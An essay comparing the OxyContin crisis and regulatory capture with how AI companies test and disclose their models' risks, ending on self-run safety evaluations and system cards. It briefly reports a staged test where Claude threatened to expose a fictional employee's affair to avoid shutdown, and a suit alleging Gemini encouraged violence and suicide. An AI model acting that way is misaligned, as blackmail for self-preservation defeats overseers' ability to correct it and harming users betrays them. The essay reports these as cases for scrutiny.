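# The opioid crisis as a warning for AI: manufacturers' safety claims, marketing and regulatory capture

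## The OxyContin case and why AI is compared with it

The opioid crisis is the long rise in addiction and fatal overdoses that followed a surge in prescriptions for strong painkillers in the United States from the mid-1990s. The best-known of these painkillers is OxyContin, which the drug company Purdue Pharma began to sell in 1996 with assurances about addiction that the evidence did not support. Regulators were slow to correct those assurances, and much of what the company knew became public only through court cases. Executives, lawyers and commentators now cite the case as a warning for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies also run most of the safety tests on their own products. The comparison combines separate claims about evidence, marketing, regulators and corporate silence, some of which may be right even if others are wrong.

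### Opioids, dependence and addiction

Opioids are drugs that attach to opioid receptors, which are proteins on nerve cells in the brain, spinal cord and gut. They dull pain and can cause euphoria, but they also slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. Morphine and codeine come from the opium poppy, and chemists make oxycodone and heroin by altering compounds from the poppy. Fentanyl is fully synthetic and far stronger.

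Doctors have good reasons to use prescription opioids, above all for severe pain after surgery or from cancer. So McDonald, Eide and colleagues (2024), in *Pills and the damage done*, do not class them with alcohol and tobacco as "unhealthy commodities". But they see a commercial similarity, because in all three markets addicted customers buy more, buy more often and bring in most of the profit.

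Physical dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug, so stopping it causes withdrawal symptoms such as aches, sweating, vomiting and sleeplessness. Even a patient who follows a prescription exactly can develop it. Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm. Either can occur without the other, and a former user can relapse years after withdrawal has ended. A chatbot puts no substance into the body, so it cannot cause physical dependence in this sense. Researchers dispute whether "addiction" is the right word for heavy chatbot use, though *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI policy, lists addiction among the risks policymakers overlook.

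Oxycodone was already an old drug when Purdue put it into OxyContin, but the slow-release tablet was new. An ordinary oxycodone tablet releases its dose quickly and wears off within about six hours, so a patient in constant pain must take several a day. OxyContin released the drug slowly over 12 hours. The economist David Powell (2025), in *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis*, calls this 12-hour formula the product's key innovation. To last that long, a tablet had to contain much more oxycodone than an ordinary one, and the slow release worked only if the patient swallowed it whole. Crushing or dissolving the tablet released the full 12-hour dose at once. An 80-milligram tablet, a strength Purdue added after the launch, then delivered as much oxycodone as sixteen ordinary 5-milligram tablets. McDonald and colleagues recount that Purdue nonetheless advertised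 the drug as long-acting and therefore "less prone to abuse".

### The company, the regulators and the doctors

Purdue was a private company owned by branches of the Sackler family. It could not sell OxyContin until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Under this system of premarket approval, a maker must persuade the agency, with evidence, that a drug is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA also approves the label, the prescribing information that sets what a maker may claim for the drug. If serious dangers emerge, the agency can require a boxed warning, its strongest type of warning.

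The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the law on the same medicines. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, the legal class for drugs with an accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse. The DEA registers the companies and doctors who handle such drugs, and each year it sets quotas on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. Wholesalers deliver the tablets to pharmacies. Fortune (2017) reported accusations against three of them, Cardinal Health, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, by Joe Rannazzisi, a former DEA official, who said the three held almost 90 per cent of the wholesale market.

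Patients could lawfully obtain OxyContin only with a prescription. This safeguard was weaker than it looked, because doctors learned part of what they knew about opioids from training and seminars that manufacturers paid for. When OxyContin arrived, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas monitored prescribers more closely than other states through triplicate programmes, which required doctors to write every Schedule II prescription on a three-part state form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another and the state received the third.

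### From approval to the present

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995, and Purdue launched it the following month. The agency added a boxed warning in 2001, and in 2003 it sent Purdue a warning letter about advertisements that omitted or played down the drug's risks. A Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding in 2007. In 2010 Purdue replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to crush. Opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, and the federal government declared a public health emergency in 2017, more than two decades after the launch. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty to further federal charges in 2020. In late 2025 a court approved a bankruptcy deal worth about $7 billion, covering the company and the Sacklers, according to the emergency doctor Matt Bivens (2026). Overdose deaths have fallen from their peak. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes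 and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives 105,007 deaths for 2023 and 79,384 for 2024. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) gives the latest provisional estimate as nearly 68,000 for the year to March 2026, about 9,500 fewer than in the year before.

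Those totals cover every drug and three overlapping epidemics. Prescription opioids drove the deaths from the late 1990s. Heroin deaths began to climb in 2010, and illicitly made fentanyl reached US cities around 2013, where, McDonald and colleagues write, deaths rose almost immediately. Most of the deaths now involve fentanyl. Purdue did not make the heroin or the illicit fentanyl, so the 105,007 deaths of 2023 cannot simply be attributed to OxyContin. But the later phases are linked to the first. Powell finds that places with more exposure to OxyContin's launch continued to have more overdose deaths after the market had moved to illegal drugs, though he allows that demand for drugs may also have played a part.

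Opioids' share of overdose deaths has also fallen. Powell puts it at over 75 per cent in 2023. In 2025 it was a little under two-thirds, based on the 44,564 opioid deaths reported in The News in Data's *Opioids Killed 44,564 Americans In 2025* and the provisional total of 69,973 overdose deaths in EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures*. The CDC lists wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), more addiction treatment and changes in the illegal supply as possible reasons for the fall in deaths, but it has not determined how much each contributed. Jennings counts 430 counties where deaths rose in the latest year.

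### Who has compared AI with opioids, and what they claimed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew the comparison in a CBS *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025. He said his company talks so much about what could go wrong because AI companies that don't could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept silent about them. His comparison was about disclosure, and he did not liken chatbots to drugs or accuse any AI company of hiding a known harm.

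Amodei also stands to benefit from the remark. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, and Amodei has said that "businesses value trust and reliability" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Critics call the company's warnings "safety theater". Amodei replies that outsiders can already verify some of the warnings and that others depend on the future. Anthropic published, for instance, a staged test in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. The company would have had little reason to release that if it wanted only to reassure its customers.

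Lawyers have also compared AI with opioids on liability. In the Bloomberg Law article *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), Hayden Miller, a partner at Brown Rudnick, discusses a suit alleging that Google's Gemini encouraged a user towards a mass shooting and then suicide, and asks whether such cases will stay isolated. Opioid makers looked safe from mass litigation in 2012. There were 81.3 opioid prescriptions per 100 people, prosecutors were pursuing corrupt doctors and "pill mills" rather than manufacturers, and appeal courts had blocked attempts at class actions. The government also seemed friendly, and in 2013 the DEA approved a record oxycodone quota of nearly 154 tonnes. Then in 2017 the federal courts consolidated 64 opioid cases before one judge. More than 3,000 have followed, many of them from states, local governments and tribes that claimed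 public nuisance, which avoided some of the problems of proving product liability. Purdue and several other defendants went bankrupt.

Miller forecasts that suits against chatbot makers could move the same way, from single bereaved families to class actions and public plaintiffs. The forecast rests on two precedents, opioids and social media, which Miller could choose knowing that litigation over them had grown. Part of it has since come true. Eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A growing number of suits shows that plaintiffs think they have a case, but it can't show that chatbots harm people on anything like the scale of opioids, or that their makers deceived anyone.

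Other writers mention the opioid case only briefly or use a different comparison. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI needs a warning label before it’s too late* groups Purdue with the tobacco companies and argues that warnings should come before the harm. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, compares AI with tobacco and social media rather than opioids. Brookings, a Washington research institute, treats companion chatbots (those that people use as a friend, partner or confidant) as a public health problem. It notes that drugs and medical devices need proof of safety before they reach the market, whereas information technology has not needed it.

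That last difference determines how much we can learn about AI from the opioid case. Tobacco is as good an example as OxyContin of companies knowing of a danger and saying nothing. But with OxyContin, the FDA also reviewed the drug before it was sold, approved it and still failed to prevent the harm. American AI has had no such regulator. CBS News reported that, as of late 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Chatbot users also don't need to go through a doctor. Anyone who wants an FDA for AI therefore has to account for the FDA's approval of OxyContin.

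### What regulatory capture means and how to prove it

One common explanation of the FDA's failure is regulatory capture, in which an industry, by its own efforts, steers its regulator or the rules away from the public interest and toward the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Almost every lobbied rule would qualify under that definition. The stricter one comes from two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2013), who require that the steering be consistent or repeated and that it happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, explains that they had grown tired of accusations without proof.

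Each part of the strict definition of capture needs its own evidence. An accuser must first say what the public interest required, usually by citing the purpose that the legislature wrote into the statute. For the FDA that purpose is fairly clear, since the law requires it to keep unsafe and ineffective drugs off the market. For AI this standard is often missing because there may be no statute to depart from, and the argument then turns to how companies influenced the writing or blocking of a law. The accuser must next show that decisions repeatedly favoured the industry at the public's expense, that the industry worked for those decisions, and that its work made a difference. Letters, draft rules that officials copied from a company's text, payments and job offers can help show this. A bad outcome is not enough on its own, and in an article for ProMarket Carpenter warns that "an inefficient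 set of regulations does not equate to capture".

The main rival explanation to regulatory capture is honest error. A reviewer who reads a weak study, believes it and approves a misleading sentence on a label has made a mistake, even if the company profits from it. Another is lack of resources, since an agency with too few staff to read the advertisements will miss false ones, whoever placed them. These explanations can overlap with capture, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If an industry lobbies to keep its regulator's budget small, the staff shortage is a product of capture. If a company gives a reviewer large amounts of favourable data and leaves out the rest, it has deliberately caused the reviewer's error. This is called information capture, the influence that regulated firms gain by supplying the technical information on which decisions rest, or by overwhelming officials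 with it. Capture can also happen through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Such moves create a motive and an opportunity to bend a decision, but they do not prove that anyone did, since agencies and companies both need people who understand the subject.

Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful than it should be, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, acknowledge that scholars have great difficulty showing that capture exists or how extensive it is. It will therefore often be right to conclude that capture has not been proved, which does not mean that it is absent.

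An accusation of regulatory capture is poor evidence that it has occurred. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of FDA rulemaking, found that interest groups tended to call a rule captured when they had not got their way. Some people fear that AI companies will lobby for weak rules, while others fear that they will lobby for strict ones. When Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out with Claude, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", Rogelberg reports. The investor David Sacks likewise accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune (2026). Strict rules can be a form of capture if they shut out rivals and do nothing for the public, but Sacks and LeCun would have to prove this by the same steps as anyone else.

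### Four questions to ask of drugs and of AI

"Regulatory capture" describes only the regulator's part. Four questions help find where a safety claim went wrong, for a painkiller or an AI model: who produced the evidence, what it could show, what the public was told, and who could check the claim.

Drug companies pay for most of the trials of their own drugs, and AI developers run most of the safety evaluations of their own models, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. This gives the company control over which tests are run and which results are published, though it doesn't prove that the results are biased. Even an honest test covers only some conditions of use. A five-sentence letter to a medical journal in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids, but its data didn't cover people who would take them at home for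 years. Similarly, an AI model that behaves well in a short test may behave differently over months of conversation with a lonely user.

A company's public statements have to be compared with what it knew at the time, with the date of each. A false statement is worse than an omission, which is worse than disclosing a risk only in a technical document that few customers read. In AI, that document is usually the system card, in which a developer reports a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards at release.

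Checking a company's safety claims takes access to its information as well as skill. In 1995 Purdue's trial data was available to the FDA but not to prescribing doctors. An outside evaluator of AI, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims, sees only what the developer agrees to show unless the law requires more. Access is also much less useful when it comes late. Powell learned how Purdue had planned the launch of OxyContin from internal company documents, which he got through public records requests in Florida, Washington and West Virginia after investigations and court cases there had unsealed them. By then the drug had been on the market for more than twenty years.

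## How thin research became a claim that opioids were safe

Before the 1990s, most American doctors avoided opioids for long-lasting pain unless the patient had cancer, largely because they feared causing addiction. By the end of that decade, many had heard that addiction was rare among patients who took opioids for pain. Very little research supported this claim, and the best-known source cited for it was the five-sentence letter of 1980.

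### A letter about hospital patients

Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who worked on a drug surveillance programme at Boston University Medical Center, published the letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They had gone through the programme's files on 39,946 hospital patients and found 11,882 who had received at least one opioid. Among these they counted four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, and they considered only one of them major. One of the four had taken Percodan, which contains oxycodone. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of addiction. The full text, reprinted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, gives no doses, lengths of treatment or account of how anyone looked for addiction.

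Four cases among 11,882 patients is about 0.03 per cent. There is no particular reason to doubt the four cases as a count of what hospital staff noticed and wrote down. But the 11,882 included patients who received only a single dose, and most stays were short. Staff controlled the supply, so patients had little chance to take extra tablets or run out early. Addiction that developed after a patient went home would not have appeared in the files. The fraction is also slightly mismatched, because Porter and Jick left people with a history of addiction out of the four cases but apparently not out of the 11,882.

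The large number of patients does not help with any of this. Suppose one patient in ten becomes addicted over a year of daily use, but nobody does in the first month. A study that follows each patient for a week will find no addiction, whether it includes a hundred patients or a million. Adding patients makes the one-week figure more precise but provides no evidence about the rest of the year.

Porter and Jick did not claim in their 1980 letter to have studied chronic pain or treatment at home. Jick later regretted the letter's part in the crisis, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets*.

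### What 608 later papers made of the letter

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, published in 2017 by Leung and colleagues in Toronto, traced how other writers had used the letter. The team collected every citation they could find from the letter's publication to 30 March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing paper portrayed the letter's conclusions, using an adapted version of an established scheme for classifying citations. They also checked whether the paper mentioned that the patients were in hospital. For comparison, the team counted citations of other letters that the journal had printed at about the same time.

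Those other letters had a median of 11 citations, while Porter and Jick's had 608. Of the 608 papers that cited it, 439 (72 per cent) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 per cent) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

Some authors went much further than leaving out a detail. One wrote in 1998 that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Another assumed in 1994 that the letter concerned cancer patients. As late as 2014, a paper on morphine called the letter a study and cited it as evidence that medical opioid addiction was "very rare".

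The more common error was smaller and probably easier to make. Writers left out that Porter and Jick had described hospital patients with no history of addiction. Without "hospital", the claim covers patients in general, and without "no history of addiction" as well, it covers everybody in pain. Each version still cites a leading journal, and few readers look up the reference. News reports about the Toronto analysis made similar mistakes. Inverse summarised the letter as meaning that patients with chronic pain were very unlikely to become addicted, although the letter does not mention chronic pain. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* reported that about 80 per cent of citations used the letter to justify opioids, but that was the share that failed to mention that the patients were in hospital, not the share that made the argument. Companies and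 journalists can make the same error with an AI safety test by quoting the result without the test's conditions.

Leung and colleagues believed this pattern of citation had contributed to the crisis by easing prescribers' fears. Their data clearly show the miscitation but not its effect on prescribing, because the team counted papers, not doctors' decisions. Citations may have jumped in 1996 because OxyContin's promotion spread the letter, or because growing interest in treating pain contributed to both the promotion and the citations. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. They treated it as an example of how drug companies and others exerted influence. The journal has since attached a warning to the letter, a step Becker and Fiellin call unprecedented.

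### Thirty-eight patients, and then one

Some evidence did concern long-term treatment outside hospital. In 1986 the pain specialists Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley published *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain*, a review of 38 patients' records. Half of the patients had taken opioids for at least four years, and two-thirds took less than the equivalent of 20 milligrams of morphine a day. Twenty-four patients described their relief as acceptable or better, and 14 as inadequate. Portenoy and Foley saw few substantial gains in work or social life that they could credit to the drugs. Treatment became hard to manage in two patients, both of whom had abused drugs before. They concluded that opioids could be a safe and more humane choice than surgery or no treatment for people with intractable pain and no history of drug abuse.

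That was a reasonable argument for a proper trial but weak evidence about risk, because the study had no comparison group and covered only patients whose doctors had kept them on opioids. People who had done badly and stopped were less likely to be included. The sample was also very small. Even if the 38 patients had been chosen at random, two problem cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 18 per cent. *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* reports that other authors have nonetheless cited the paper more than 500 times, and that critics blame it for leading to widespread opioid prescribing for chronic pain.

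The idea of "pseudoaddiction" came from a single patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia whom David Weissman and David Haddox described in 1989. He was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain, and his doctors first ordered 5 milligrams of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, as needed. After a few days he was asking for doses early, requesting particular drugs, and moaning and grimacing to get them. Weissman and Haddox argued that this behaviour, which staff might have taken for addiction, was due to pain, and that his doctors had given him too little morphine, too far apart. They recommended trusting the patient and giving opioids in adequate, timely doses.

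They may well have been right about this patient. The idea is harder to apply to someone with a bad back who has run out of tablets early for the third time. Supporters of pseudoaddiction proposed giving more opioids and seeing whether the behaviour stopped. But a person with an addiction will also stop seeking the drug, at least for a while, after receiving it, so a doctor who relies on this test will raise the dose of some patients who are addicted. In 2003, one group of supporters proposed using the same 12 diagnostic criteria for both conditions. A patient who met at least three would be considered addicted if the behaviour had nothing to do with pain, and pseudoaddicted if it did. This assumes that a person cannot have both pain and an addiction, but many do, and withdrawal itself is painful.

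*Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 publications in the medical database Medline that used the term. None had tried to test whether pseudoaddiction existed as a separate condition. Of the 224, 206 simply accepted the concept and only 18 gave any argument about it. Twelve of the 18 were in favour, four were against and two treated it as a social label.

Greene and Chambers also looked for drug company funding. Of the 224 publications, 22 disclosed it, and nine of those named Purdue. Four of the 12 supportive papers disclosed company funding, while none of the other six did. That fits the suspicion that money favoured the concept, but the sample is small, and all four funded papers would still have been supportive about one time in six if funding were unrelated to opinion. The original 1989 paper listed no company support. Some supporters also changed their minds. By 2011,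 Passik and colleagues wrote that others had stretched the concept beyond its intended scope.

### How companies used the research

Purdue did not fill the gaps. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis of the OxyContin trials that the company submitted to Canada's drug regulator. The longest lasted 24 days, and none seriously tried to measure misuse or addiction. Two of the trial reports mentioned the risk of misuse without formally evaluating it, and Purdue published neither. A 24-day trial can show whether a tablet relieves pain for 12 hours, but, like the 1980 letter, it can't show what happens after a year.

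The industry relied heavily on papers that already existed. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) picked five inaccurate claims that opioid companies had made and identified 15 papers that supported them. The claims included that opioids were "rarely" addictive if a doctor prescribed them for pain, that no dose was too high, and that screening questionnaires could identify the patients who would become addicted. The researchers then searched for the 15 titles in an archive of company documents that litigation had made public. They found 3,666 documents and sorted them by type, with two people coding each one separately.

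One was a template letter that Purdue sent to its sales force for answering doctors who worried about addiction. It cited Porter and Jick and misstated how long the patients had been on opioids. Some company trainers used studies of short-term pain to support claims about chronic pain. Other documents cited the papers with little or no discussion. An application to the FDA concerning Roxicodone, an immediate-release oxycodone tablet, listed Porter and Jick, and Portenoy and Foley, among its references without discussing either paper. Gupta and colleagues argue that such references made the application look better supported than it was.

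Not all of the 3,666 documents show deception. The archive comes from lawsuits, some of the documents are testimony about the papers, and many are academic articles by people outside the companies. The researchers chose the claims because they already knew they were inaccurate, so the study doesn't measure how often the industry cited research fairly. It is much better evidence of how the claims spread. In 2014, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder, and cited the 1989 case report. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not have known how thin the evidence was.

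### The money behind the messengers

Opioid companies paid specialists, medical societies and patients' charities. A doctor is likely to discount a claim from a sales representative, but the same claim is more persuasive when it comes from one of these sources.

Manufacturers gave more than $60 million to nonprofit organisations over two decades, according to a 2020 Senate Finance Committee investigation reported in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Nonprofits Helped Fuel the Opioid Crisis*. The recipients included patient groups and doctors' associations, and internal documents show that the companies valued them as credible messengers. A Senate report that Claire McCaskill released in 2018 had found nearly $9 million in payments from five opioid makers to 14 such groups between 2012 and 2017. These totals establish that the groups had a conflict of interest, but showing that a payment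 bought a particular statement takes documents about that statement.

HIFA's *Opioid drugs (37) What is the role of the pharmaceutical industry?* (2026) quotes research by Bowra and colleagues, who found that Purdue created some pain advocacy groups, co-opted others, and placed messages favourable to opioids in international guidance. Professional guidance mattered because doctors use it to decide what counts as good care. In 1997 two American pain societies published a joint consensus statement that supported opioids for chronic pain and described the risk of new addiction as low. Haddox, who co-wrote the pseudoaddiction paper, chaired the committee that wrote the statement and later worked for Purdue. McDonald and colleagues report that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advised the government on opioid policy, received about $19 million from the Sacklers.

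American doctors must keep taking courses to stay licensed, and many of the courses that cited Gupta and colleagues' 15 papers had grants or sponsorship from opioid firms. In 2007 the American Medical Association offered training in pain management with a grant from Purdue. In *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals*, Lee, Tsui and colleagues concluded from industry documents that gaps in doctors' training may have left some of them more open to this kind of persuasion.

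The companies also paid specialists to speak, and there is now considerable research on whether doctors who receive industry payments prescribe differently. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (2026) reviews ten American studies. In 38 of 44 comparisons, industry payments were associated with more opioid prescribing or spending. The ten studies overlap heavily in the years and doctors they cover, so they are not ten independent confirmations. Companies also have reason to pay doctors who already prescribe a lot, which would produce the same pattern even if the payments had no effect on prescribing. *Drug company gifts, meals, and payments to doctors lead to worse prescribing* (Ferdinand, 2026) describes a broader Cochrane review of 93 studies, which found that doctors who accepted gifts, meals and payments prescribed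 less appropriately and at higher cost.

Opioid marketing targeted veterans in particular. Many had chronic pain, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs their health system, had made treating pain a national priority in 1998. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* (2025) examines a coalition that the drug company Janssen set up. The study searched the litigation archive for references to veterans and sorted the results with an AI tool for legal documents, under human supervision. It found educational material that minimised the risk of addiction and exaggerated the long-term benefits, as well as ghostwriting, in which a company has a text written for someone else to sign. The coalition's stories appealed to empathy, stressing the urgency of immediate relief and giving less attention to later harm.

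Other work suggests that Janssen was not alone. *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* describes a 2009 book for returning soldiers, *Exit Wounds*, which presented opioids as something people in pain deserved. A case study summarised in *Case Study Reveals How Industry Groups Promoted Opioid Narratives to Veterans* (2026) found that drug companies had funded veteran advocacy campaigns that promoted opioids and played down addiction. The share of veterans in VA care who received opioid prescriptions rose from about 19 per cent in 2004 to 33 per cent in 2012, according to DAV's *How and why the VA changed how it treats veterans’ chronic pain*. The campaigns, the VA's own pain policy and the number of soldiers coming home wounded from Iraq and Afghanistan may all have contributed to that rise, but none of these studies separates the causes.

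All this gave an ordinary family doctor a misleading sense of agreement. The doctor might hear from a lecturer that addiction was rare, then read it in a society's statement and again in a patient group's leaflet. These looked like separate sources, but if they all relied on the same letter and the same 38 patients, the second and third added no evidence. Doctors did start prescribing opioids for chronic pain more often and more extensively in the late 1990s, according to the economists William Evans and Ethan Lieber, cited in DeStazio's *Notre Dame researchers find doctors played a critical role*.

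### What the specialists got right

Many people who promoted opioids were responding to a real problem. In 1973 Richard Marks and Edward Sachar interviewed 37 hospital patients who were taking opioids for pain and found that nearly three-quarters were still in moderate or severe distress. Their doctors tended to prescribe too little and to overestimate the risk of addiction. The study showed that fear of addiction could leave sick people suffering, and the 1989 leukaemia case looks like an example. But this study was also small and limited to hospital patients, so it couldn't justify years of opioids for back pain.

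Several of the campaigners began without company backing. Penney Cowan started the American Chronic Pain Association at a kitchen table in 1980, with her husband as a fellow volunteer, because she had felt alone with her pain. The group later grew after opioid makers donated to it, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy found few other sources of money for such a group. *Stigma, Scarcity and the Price of Legitimacy* (Eisenkraft Klein, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 professional pain advocates in Canada and describes similar pressures, including a lack of institutional support. People looking back on their own conduct have reasons to describe it kindly. But a company that wants a sympathetic message doesn't need to corrupt anyone if it can find people who already believe it and pay for them to reach a wider audience.

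Sincerity is therefore a fair defence of some of the people who made the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim was true. Nor does a study's funding settle whether its findings are true. McDonald and colleagues cite research showing that industry sponsorship tilts drug studies towards the sponsor's interests, even after allowing for other sources of bias. Sponsored studies deserve closer checking for that reason, but a paper with no sponsor can be just as weak, as the 1989 case report was.

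The reaction against opioids has also done harm. In Olinger's *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* (2026), doctors and advocates say that rules meant to curb abuse now leave some people with chronic pain without relief. Lynn Webster, a pain doctor, argues for better care of both chronic pain and addiction in Behavioral Health News' *When Opioid Narratives Become Policy* (2026). Webster helped create one of the screening questionnaires on Gupta and colleagues' list, which is a reason to read the argument carefully but does not make the patients' complaints untrue.

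### What better studies found about addiction and benefit

Later studies of people who took opioids for months or years produced very different estimates of addiction. *Long-term opioid management for chronic noncancer pain* (2010), a Cochrane review by Noble and colleagues, gives the most favourable serious estimate. It found signs of addiction in 0.27 per cent of patients in the studies that reported on it, but most of those studies had screened out people with a history of addiction, and few had checked systematically for signs of addiction. Another review, cited by Greene and Chambers, found rates from 0 to 50 per cent across studies.

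Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Older diagnostic rules treated tolerance (needing more of a drug for the same effect) and withdrawal as signs of addiction, which could have inflated the high figures. Boscarino and colleagues tested this in 2011 by applying two sets of rules to patients on long-term opioids. Under the older set, 35.5 per cent had an opioid use disorder at some time in their lives. Under the newer set, which does not count tolerance and withdrawal in patients under proper medical supervision, the figure was 34.9 per cent. So counting physical dependence as addiction explains very little of that result. But some of these patients may have developed the disorder before their treatment began, so the lifetime figure cannot show how many the prescription harmed.

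A newer and much larger review, *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (Thomas et al., 2024), gives a middle figure. It combined 148 studies covering more than 4.3 million patients. About 9.3 per cent had a diagnosis of dependence or opioid use disorder, and nearly 30 per cent showed signs or symptoms of one. The 9.3 per cent figure mixes dependence with addiction, and the studies vary a great deal. Still, disagreement over definitions can't plausibly explain the gap between this figure and the 1980 fraction. Among a million long-term patients, a doctor using the 1980 fraction would expect about 340 cases, while 9.3 per cent would mean 93,000.

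Opioids also turned out to relieve chronic pain less than had been claimed. *Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain* (Busse et al., 2018) combined 96 randomised trials and found that opioids reduced pain by about 0.7 of a centimetre more than a placebo on a 10-centimetre scale. Some patients gained much more than this average and others gained nothing. Most of the trials lasted weeks or a few months, so they could not show whether even this modest benefit would last.

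The SPACE trial, which Krebs and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 240 patients from VA clinics who had chronic back pain or arthritis pain in the hip or knee and were not already on long-term opioids. The researchers randomly assigned them to opioids or to other medicines, starting with drugs such as paracetamol and ibuprofen-type painkillers, and adjusted treatment in both groups as needed. After 12 months, pain interfered with daily life almost equally in the two groups, scoring 3.4 out of 10 with opioids and 3.3 with the other medicines. Pain was slightly more intense in the opioid group, at 4.0 against 3.5, and that group reported about twice as many side effects.

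SPACE has limits. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, most were men, and the trial did not test whether people already doing well on opioids should stop. It was also too small to measure addiction reliably, and it found no significant difference between the groups in signs of misuse. But it could show whether opioids helped people with common kinds of chronic pain more than safer drugs did over a year, which Purdue's 24-day trials could not. Its results came 22 years after OxyContin went on sale. The trial had 240 patients, and a company of Purdue's size could have afforded one like it in the 1990s.

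## How AI developers test and report the safety of their own models

Purdue had to give the FDA some evidence before it could sell OxyContin, though its trials lasted only weeks. AI developers in the United States have had no such duty and have built their own testing system. They choose which dangers to look for, write many of the tests, run them on their own models and publish the results in system cards. Some also invite outsiders to check part of the work.

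### From a danger to a sentence in a system card

AI developers choose which dangers their safety evaluations cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers possible catastrophes from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover people slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot. Developers test separately for some everyday harms, which they also choose.

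To test for a danger, evaluators have to turn it into a task they can score. The fear about automating AI research is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can make it safe. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators use smaller tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. One of its tasks came from a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, the model did open-ended research and wrote it up. A model could do well at both and still be poor at deciding what to research.

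The settings used to run a model can change its test results. A model that fails a task with one attempt may succeed with a hundred, or with better tools. For hacking tests, developers normally switch off the safeguards that customers get, because they want to know what the model itself can do. The version they test may also differ from the one they later sell.

A safety test score means little without a threshold for what is too high. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for AI research. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, and updated it between its February and August 2026 risk reports, along with the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can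 be good reasons for such updates, since early thresholds were often vague, but a company that both sets a threshold and tests its own models against it can move the threshold when a model gets close.

Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so people at the company must judge. By August 2026, models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research that the tests could no longer separate a very capable model from an even more capable one, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That leaves softer evidence, such as staff surveys on how much faster people work with AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research criticised one such survey, reported in a system card, and asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

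Finally, the developer writes the system card. The card for Mythos 5.1 included a summary that METR drafted. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The developer alone chooses which dangers to assess, the thresholds and most of the wording. Outsiders take part mainly in testing and judging, and only when the developer invites them.

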